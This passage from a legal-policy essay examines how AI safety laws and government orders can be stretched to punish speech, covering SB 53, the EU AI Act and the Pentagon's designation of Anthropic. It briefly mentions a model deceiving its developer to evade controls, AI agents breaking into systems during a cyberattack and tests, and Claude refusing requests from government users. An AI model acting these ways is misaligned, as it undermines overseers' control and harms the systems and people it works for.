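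The most loosely worded item is evading the control of a "user". Patel worries that officials would treat any model that refuses their orders as dangerously autonomous. If the government is the user, a lawyer could describe a refusal as evading its control. The casualty threshold rules out most such cases, but it might not rule out a refusal during a military operation.

The clause in SB 53 that comes closest to regulating speech bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models. If a chief executive says in an interview that fears about the company's latest model are overblown, the attorney general could call that misleading. The statute exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who is honest but unreasonable has no protection. The Philippine Supreme Court now requires more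 than unreasonableness before a court can punish someone for criticizing an official. Companies are already subject to similar rules about what they tell investors, but an official who wanted to punish an outspoken company would find this clause easier to use than the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Systemic risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a casualty threshold. The definition, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 3*, covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable negative effects on such things as public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". A minister might sincerely believe that a chatbot telling 100 million people to oppose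 a tariff was bad for society as a whole.

The company's best defense is the word "specific", because chatbots could already criticize tariffs in 2023, so the risk does not come from anything new in the latest models. A regulator could answer that the latest models are more persuasive. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, weakens this defense because it counts "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among systemic risks. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. A regulator who relied on this one would have to decide whether the criticism of the tariff was false.

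The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show they comply with the Act, is more precise. Its safety chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, names four risks that signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalized messages.

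The word "persuasion" in the Code is worrying because good arguments persuade people too. Answering a user's question about tariffs is hardly strategic targeting, but a chatbot that brought up tariffs unprompted with millions of voters before an election might qualify, and a regulator would have good reason to investigate. The Code's glossary defines deception more loosely, as model behavior that systematically produces false beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. A popular chatbot gives similar answers to the same question all day, so almost any mistake it makes is systematic. However, the Code also lists risks to freedom of expression among those that companies should consider, which a signatory could cite if officials pressed it to suppress an opinion.

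Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain manipulative uses of AI, is harder to stretch. *Recital 29* describes techniques that impair people's free choice, often without their noticing, and that may distort their behavior in a significantly harmful way. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a case must meet several conditions at once. That is a high threshold, although some of the conditions are highly subjective and the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

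Regulators could test for manipulation without judging opinions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google researchers separately measure how often a model uses manipulative cues and how it affects people. A rule based on the cues would treat a chatbot the same whether it frightened users into opposing a tariff or into supporting it. A rule based only on the effects would also cover honest arguments that change people's minds.

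Some laws and bills don't define their terms this carefully. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that even "safety" has no settled meaning. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used it to cover discrimination and bias, while California's SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. The GUARD Act, a US chatbot bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved, uses vague verbs. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objects in *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (The Blaze, 2026) that it would penalize companies up to $100,000 per violation if their chatbots "encourage" or "promote" certain content. Officials would decide when a frank discussion of a subject counts as promoting it.

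### Governments that have already acted on chatbot answers

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, applied consumer protection law to a political opinion. Several chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, called the answers a possible deceptive business practice and demanded internal records. Microsoft got a letter even though its Copilot had declined to rank anyone. A company has to pay lawyers to answer such a letter even if the state never sues.

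The same month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on writing these terms into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

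The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and the order allows a chatbot to argue against tariffs when a user asks it to. But a vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting down its system. A company that sells one model to everybody may find it easier to make the model more cautious for all users than to build a separate version for the government.

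On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara, Turkey, blocked some of the content that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had posted on X. The authorities said the content had insulted President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). A Turkish law professor said in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) that the order covered about 50 posts.

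Two months later, a court ordered Grok's whole X account blocked under a law that lets courts restrict content to protect national security and public order. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security* reports that the July ruling had also cited national security. Whatever the stated grounds, the complaint seems to have arisen from rude remarks about a president. X had not carried out the second order when bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* reported it in September 2025, and Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* also found the account still reachable from inside the country.

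China controls chatbots' answers before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the country's image or undermines social stability. An answer about tariffs could easily fall under either ban. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns these rules into a test. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a bank of permitted ones. The standard restricts speech even though its thresholds are exact, so numerical precision alone does not protect speech.

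Missouri and Turkey used laws that were not written for AI, so a narrow definition in an AI safety statute would not have stopped either.

### Whether chatbot answers are protected speech

American courts would almost certainly strike down a law that barred people from criticizing tariffs. They have not settled whether the First Amendment gives a chatbot's answers the same protection.

Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that constitutional speech protections don't cover what a model writes, because nobody with constitutional rights is speaking. The model has no rights. Its developer built it to discuss nearly anything, including ideas the developer has never considered or would reject, so the answers are not the developer's message. Users ask questions because they want to hear something new, so the answers are not their message either. A company's speech rights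 come from its people, none of whom wrote the text.

In Salib's view, a chatbot's answers still get some protection, because people have an interest in hearing speech even when the speaker has no rights, and because they use chatbots as tools for their own speech. But courts apply milder tests to these interests. If only the listeners' interest is at stake, the government needs just a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason to restrict the answers. Salib expects rules against deadly outputs to survive most easily. Rules against deceptive outputs would need more careful drafting, and rules against bigoted outputs would face the most trouble.

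Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also appeals to the listener but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Barthold, who works at the technology think tank TechFreedom, relies partly on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people tell the post office they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. Interfering with readers was enough to make the law unconstitutional, even though the authors were abroad. Barthold adds that AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails, and that the Court has protected such choices by newspapers, parade organizers and social media companies. Barthold also argues that calling a chatbot a product makes no difference, because books are products too.

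The milder test that Salib describes resembles the one in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), where the Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. A ban on criticizing tariffs looks more like *Lamont*, because it would burden political material inside the country and nobody would be asking to cross a border. The choice of test matters a great deal for abusive enforcement, because the Court in *Mandel* refused to look behind the government's stated reason, and a company that suspects a pretext needs a judge to examine that reason.

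One of the first rulings on whether chatbot output is speech was inconclusive. A Florida mother sued Character.AI after her son killed himself following conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left the question open for later and let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Barthold notes that the case then settled, so no higher court will review the ruling.

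Courts considered whether computer code is speech in the 1990s, when US export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A district court held that his code was speech. An appeals panel agreed about source code, which programmers write and read, but did not extend this to the machine-readable version. The panel's opinion never became binding precedent.

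Mark and Scher (2025) infer from this history, in *Governing AI R&D*, that the First Amendment probably protects an AI model's algorithms but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. That seems right, since people rarely read weights to find out what somebody thinks. The lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) argues more broadly, in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, that developing software is generally protected expression unless the developer intends a crime. The encryption cases do not go that far. If Mark and Scher are right, a government could much more easily stop a company from publishing a model's weights.

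### Licensing and prior restraint

A prior restraint legally bars someone from publishing something, rather than penalizing them afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints because the public never sees what the government suppressed and cannot judge whether the suppression was justified. If a model or its answers count as speech, a rule that requires companies to get a license before releasing a model is a prior restraint.

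Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a license for models as an administrative restraint if the procedure was fair. They are more doubtful about classifying AI research the way the United States classifies nuclear secrets. To defend such classification in court, the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

The Supreme Court set out what a fair procedure requires in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The board must decide within a short, fixed time. To refuse a film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule quickly. The Court later relaxed these requirements for permits that don't depend on content, such as permits to use a park.

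A model license on these terms would list the dangerous capabilities in the statute and give the agency perhaps a few weeks to test for them. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model. That would stop an official from punishing a critic by delaying a decision on its application, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model before the agency had finished testing it. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may already be too slow for AI. The voluntary federal scheme of June 2026 avoids the problem, but in an unsatisfying way, because officials never formally refuse anything and a court therefore has no refusal to review.

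### Intent requirements, neutrality and exclusions

Lawmakers often try to protect speech by punishing only people who knew that what they published was false. California did this in 2024 with AB 2839, which banned the knowing or reckless spread of "materially deceptive" election content. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block such content. Christopher Kohls sued after making a parody campaign ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, and AB 2839 because it violated the First Amendment.

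AB 2839 had an intent requirement and an exception for satire, but neither protected satire enough. The ban depended partly on whether a video was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, which most political satire aims to do. Satirists could avoid the ban by adding a label, but the law required letters so large that the label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

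Intent is also an awkward test for AI because it is unclear what it means for a model to intend something. A statute can instead apply the test to what the developer knew or meant. That would protect a company whose chatbot happened to criticize a tariff, but it would not stop an official from demanding years of the company's internal messages to find out what it meant. Nigeria's experience with its narrowed cyberstalking law suggests that a knowledge requirement mainly helps people who can hold out until trial.

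A safety rule can be neutral about viewpoint, even though it cannot be completely neutral about content. A ban on instructions for making nerve gas, for example, depends on what the instructions contain. Testing for capabilities is a good way to achieve viewpoint neutrality, because whether a model can help a novice make nerve gas does not depend on anyone's politics.

Capability tests would also partly answer Byrne's worry about outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that they work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Byrne expects them to become censors. He cites an advertising alliance that, according to the House Judiciary Committee, pressed Twitter to silence Trump. An evaluator whose legal task is to test for help with weapons or cyberattacks has no legitimate reason to review a chatbot's views on trade, but one whose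 task is to look for harm to "society as a whole" could claim that those views are relevant.

Express exclusions are easy to add, and a judge can apply a clear one early in a case. SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information is useful, but it would not cover an original argument generated by a model. The statute has no exclusion for opinion, journalism or research. Its list of incidents makes such an exclusion mostly unnecessary, but a law that used the EU's definition of systemic risk would badly need one.

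### What narrow definitions miss

The serious objection to narrow definitions is that they leave out real harms. Goodwin notes that SB 53 does not focus on bias, misinformation or privacy. Its casualty threshold applies to a single incident, so a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes would probably not meet it. Cyberattacks can be excluded too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, there were no reports of physical injuries. Without injuries or a billion dollars in damage, such an attack counts as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 only if the model also deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls.

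Some of these gaps are tolerable because other laws cover them. California's suit over the attack cites general statutes, and the Florida mother did not need an AI law to sue. Like Dean Ball, Patel would rather regulate specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would be illegal if a human did them. SB 53 already reflects that idea when it refers to murder, assault, extortion and theft. But general laws also contain vague words that can be stretched to cover speech, as Missouri's letters about the ranking of presidents showed.

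A reasonable compromise is to fix the kinds of harm in the statute and let an agency update the technical details in an annex. The EU does a version of this. The European Commission can change the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Moving the threshold changes which models the rules cover, while adding a use to the list can bring a new field of activity under regulation, as in Ball's story about AI tutors.

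SB 53 sets a better limit on what an agency reviews. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered, which would also help them notice if the state targeted one company and spared its rivals. The department does not review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the legislature would have to vote openly to add a new kind of harm. That is slow, and some harm may go unregulated in the meantime, but these drawbacks are worth accepting to keep an official from adding "misleading the public about tariffs" to the list.

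## Government orders aimed at a single AI company

In September 2026, a US appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Two of the three judges interpreted the word "manipulate", in a law about sabotaged computer equipment, broadly enough to permit this. A month earlier, a federal judge in California had reviewed the same events under a similar law and found that the government had punished the company for its opinions.

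The Pentagon's order was a designation, a formal finding that places one named company in a restricted legal category. Because a designation applies only to that company, an official can use it to punish a critic without affecting companies that kept quiet, or to address a real danger from one supplier. The two courts read largely the same documents and disagreed about whether the Pentagon was punishing a critic or responding to a real danger.

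### Two limits on the use of Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

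In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

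The Pentagon reasonably objected that officers who rely on a tool in combat don't want its maker deciding which lawful missions it may serve. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

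On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That would have barred a caterer that supplied an army base from using Claude to write its menus.

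Hegseth then signed a formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. CGTN (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had publicly designated a US company under these procurement laws.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives agency heads a similar power. Congress sent challenges under the 2018 law directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. Judge Lin ruled on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

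| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Do open limits on use count? | No, the law concerns covert acts | Yes, whatever the supplier's motive |
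| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Too late | Prompt enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon |

### The evidence of retaliation

A company that claims the government retaliated against its speech must prove that the speech was protected, that the government's response was harsh enough to deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. In Judge Lin's court, the burden then shifts to the government to show that it would have done the same thing if the company had not spoken. Showing that it could lawfully have done so is not enough.

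Judge Lin accepted that the contract dispute was real but found that it would not have produced these orders on its own.

Much of the evidence came from the government's own file. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael signed on March 2, the Monday after the announcements. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Unusually for an official document, the memorandum stated that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

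The memorandum's main technical claim, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, was wrong. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that the model does not change on its own, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government did not rebut this evidence. Michael repeated the shutdown warning in a court declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one, a week later. By the summer, the government was instead arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

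Both statutes allow a designation only if "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Hegseth wrote that none were. Judge Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered alternatives such as ending the contract or using the ordinary process for barring a contractor. The 2010 law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss this.

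On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Judge Lin thought officials would not behave this way toward a company they suspected of planning sabotage. She made the same point about the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

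Judge Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before issuing the orders. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Lin rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his own powers, and emphasized that the Pentagon may still choose any AI supplier.

### The appeals court's reasons

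Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They start from the text of the 2018 law, which covers a risk from "any person" rather than only from an "adversary". The majority read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, the law covers what a supplier's product might do to a government system, whatever the supplier's reasons.

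The majority then applied that reading to how Claude works. Anthropic trains its values into the model, and the D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. This argument does not depend on a remote switch, so the evidence that refuted Michael's memorandum does little to weaken it. Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that he set aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the worry about a kill switch and said the Pentagon still had an unpredictable model.

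A commander whose software refuses an order is in trouble whatever the programmer intended. That would justify refusing to buy Claude, but it does less to explain why Anthropic belonged in a separate legal category. Every large AI model is unpredictable, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin also found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcing them. The refusals she described involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

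The majority applied a similar test to the free speech claim but found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the Pentagon's action, and its chronology is persuasive. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept buying from it. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when the company finally refused the contract term. The majority concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" did not change the judges' conclusion, because the rest of his post was about access to the models.

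The majority also thought the notice was adequate. The 2018 law normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation, but an agency head can delay both if this is necessary for an urgent national security interest. The Pentagon told Anthropic about the exclusion promptly and let it object afterwards. The judges gave extra deference to the military's view of security risks. They wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

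Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that Congress wrote the law to target "nefarious actors" who use deception, not an American company that openly states its contract terms. She pointed out that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable immediately becomes a supply chain risk. She did not decide the free speech question because she thought the statute settled the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary and that the legislative record shows the law had a narrower purpose.

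Henderson's reading is better. "Manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and a general word at the end of such a list usually takes some of its meaning from the words before it. The majority's reading would also cover a software company that limits how many people can use its product at once. But the majority's reading has some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 even though the 2010 law offered a narrower model.

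### A third explanation

Both courts were choosing between two motives for the designation: fear of sabotage or unreliable software, and anger at public criticism. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the Pentagon used the designation as a threat to get a contract clause.

Michael's March 4 email fits this account, because an official who wanted the clause would keep negotiating. An official who believed Anthropic was a saboteur, or who mainly wanted to silence Amodei, would not be close to a deal with it. Hegseth's two threats on February 24 also fit. They rested on contradictory claims about Anthropic, but both pressured it to sign.

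If this is right, the dispute was about a contract, as the majority said, and the stated security reason was not the real one, as Judge Lin said. Using a sabotage law to win a contract negotiation would still be abusive enforcement unless the law allows that use, and Katsas and Henderson disagreed about whether it does.

Leverage does not fully explain the government's actions. The Pentagon could have ended the contract without forbidding contractors such as its caterers to deal with Anthropic, and the president did not need to order every other agency to stop using Claude. Those orders make more sense as a warning to other companies. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is partly why its result looks more reasonable than it would have in Judge Lin's case.

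### Where the two cases stand

Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with federal agencies other than the Pentagon and its role in contractors' non-military work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the company shut out of Pentagon contracts and of other companies' work for the Pentagon.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court overturned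 panels that had sided with the executive branch.

The government appealed Judge Lin's preliminary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's final ruling in August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again.

### The export-control letter of June 12

While both lawsuits were pending, a different department, Commerce, sent Anthropic a letter on June 12, 2026, imposing export controls on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later partly eased the controls, then withdrew them on June 30.

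Export controls require a company to get a license before it sends a product abroad or, in many cases, shares it with foreign citizens inside the country. Governments designed them for goods such as machine tools and missile parts. An AI company serves customers in many countries over the internet and employs many foreign engineers, so a sudden license requirement could disrupt most of its business.

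The letter had a plausible security reason. Officials knew what Anthropic's strongest models could do, because the company had briefed several agencies on Mythos before giving outsiders access in April. A government that thinks a model is unusually good at hacking has reason to keep it away from foreign intelligence services, and export controls are the usual tool for that. Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during tests later showed the general worry about such models was sound. The quick withdrawal could mean the company had dealt with the problem.

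The letter also looks like punishment. It arrived 11 weeks after Judge Lin's preliminary injunction stopped the Pentagon's measures. As EFF objected, rival models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary testing scheme the president had created ten days before the letter. An official who wanted a concession from Anthropic would also have withdrawn the letter once the company made one.

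The unequal treatment is the best evidence that the controls were meant to punish Anthropic, since the timing could be a coincidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous than the others, which outsiders can't check while the government's threshold stays secret. Five senators were right to ask the White House to explain the basis for the controls.

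Courts are also poorly placed to review such a letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on exports of commercial technology, exempts decisions made under it from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but a court may not rule in time to help. Judge Lin issued her preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court, and the Commerce Department's controls lasted 18 days.

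### Investigations used as pressure

A government can put pressure on a company or a critic without issuing an order. In 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, was investigating policies that insurers sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA). Some of the policies broke state law, and the insurers later paid fines. But the NRA alleged that Vullo had privately told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would go easier on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

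The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize the NRA freely, but they may not use their power over a regulated company to make it punish someone else's speech. When government lawyers argued that Anthropic's dispute was only about business terms, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court had recognized that pressure on business relationships can raise a free speech problem.

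*Vullo* is especially relevant to AI because the same New York department will administer the RAISE Act and write rules under it. The department will therefore have power over AI developers as well as the banks and insurers they may depend on. Despite the NRA's victory, an appeals court held in July 2025 that Vullo could not be sued for damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A regulator who is the first to try a new form of pressure may therefore never have to pay damages for it.

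In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent a demand for documents to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. The commission said it was examining whether groups had organized illegal advertising boycotts. A federal judge in Washington blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting, and the FTC appealed.

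The FTC can properly investigate illegal boycotts, and investigators can't prove a violation before they start looking. Pretext is therefore harder to detect in an investigation than in a penalty, since the agency does not yet have to defend any finding. But an investigation burdens its target immediately. Media Matters had to hire lawyers and decide whether to keep reporting on the commission that was investigating it. An AI safety agency with broad powers to demand records could impose similar burdens on a developer or a nonprofit that tests models without ever having to show that either had broken a rule.

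### Telling enforcement from pretext

These cases suggest five tests. None is conclusive, and each goes with a safeguard that a legislature can write into a law.

Judge Lin found no record of a supply chain concern about Anthropic before Hegseth's announcement. A contractor's background report was dated February 26, two days after the ultimatum, and contained no evidence of the claimed risk. One safeguard against deciding first and finding reasons later is to require officials to write down their findings before they act. Both statutes had such a rule, and Hegseth complied on paper with a sentence saying that milder measures were unavailable. A better rule would require the official to name each alternative and explain why it would fail, and would void any order that omitted this.

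The test has a serious weakness because a vindictive official with good legal advice could evade it by staying off social media and preparing the memorandum before acting. Much of Judge Lin's evidence existed because the president and the defense secretary insulted the company in public. In 2026 another court in her circuit upheld an order against federal employees' unions, even though officials had made hostile remarks about the unions in talking points, because the order itself contained no such language and had a legitimate security basis.

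**Does the government treat similar companies the same way?** Comparing companies is the best test when officials are careful about what they say, because it does not depend on their statements. The test works less well for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies train the most capable models, than for traffic fines and late tax returns, where it works well because there are thousands of cases. The Pentagon could also answer that Anthropic's rivals were not in the same position, since Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

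One safeguard against orders aimed at a single company is to regulate through general rules, such as a published capability test that applies to every model. An official who wants to hurt one company then has to hurt its rivals too, and they will complain. But a general rule can still be written so that it affects only one company, and general rules take time to make. The government also needs to be able to act against a single model if it has a dangerous flaw that no other model shares.

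**Is the response in proportion to the stated risk?** A mismatch between the two was the clearest warning sign in the Pentagon case. A fear that Claude might fail in combat can justify removing it from weapons systems, but not stopping the housing finance regulator from using it or forbidding a defense contractor to use it for payroll. Judges can apply this test without guessing at motives or having much technical knowledge.

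Automatic expiry helps keep orders proportionate. Anthropic's designation had no end date, so the company had to persuade somebody to lift it. If an order lapses after, say, 60 days, the official has to justify renewing it with fresh evidence, and a weak justification becomes harder to repeat as the emergency recedes. But expiry does little to prevent early damage. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the Pentagon's measures, and the company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

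**Did the company get notice and a chance to answer?** A hearing protects companies, and it also protects honest officials from their own mistakes. Michael wrongly believed that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and an engineer could have corrected him in an afternoon. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held, in a case about the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, that the government must normally let a company respond before labeling it a military risk, unless the government can show a particular need for speed.

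The exception for emergencies is the difficult part. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said that the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly. Yet Hegseth gave the military up to six months to stop using Claude. An army can't replace software overnight in the middle of a war, but if the Pentagon could keep using Claude for six months, it could probably have given Anthropic a week to reply. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic reported receiving the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration only on June 4, three months after the designation. A law could require officials who skip the hearing to state what harm they expect in the time a hearing would take, and then to hold the hearing within days.

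**Can the company fix the problem, and does the fix match the stated harm?** A lawful order against an unsafe model should identify the defect and end when the developer repairs it. A demand that doesn't address the stated harm is close to proof of pretext. In *Vullo*, the regulator allegedly offered an insurer leniency if it cut ties with gun groups, which would have done nothing about illegal insurance policies.

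The Pentagon did offer a fix, which was for Anthropic to accept the "all lawful uses" clause. This supports the majority's view that the dispute was about a contract. However, the government later told Judge Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of" its contractual rights. If that was the danger, signing the clause would not have removed it. A safety law can avoid this problem by requiring every order to state what the developer must do to have it lifted, and by limiting those conditions to the risk the order describes.

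### Why secrecy and deference weaken the safeguards

All five tests depend on a judge who can see the evidence, is willing to question it, and rules soon enough to matter. Anthropic had such a judge in California, where the government filed its whole record in public and Judge Lin ruled on the preliminary injunction in less than three weeks. In Washington, Anthropic waited 200 days for a decision. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation during that wait, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war.

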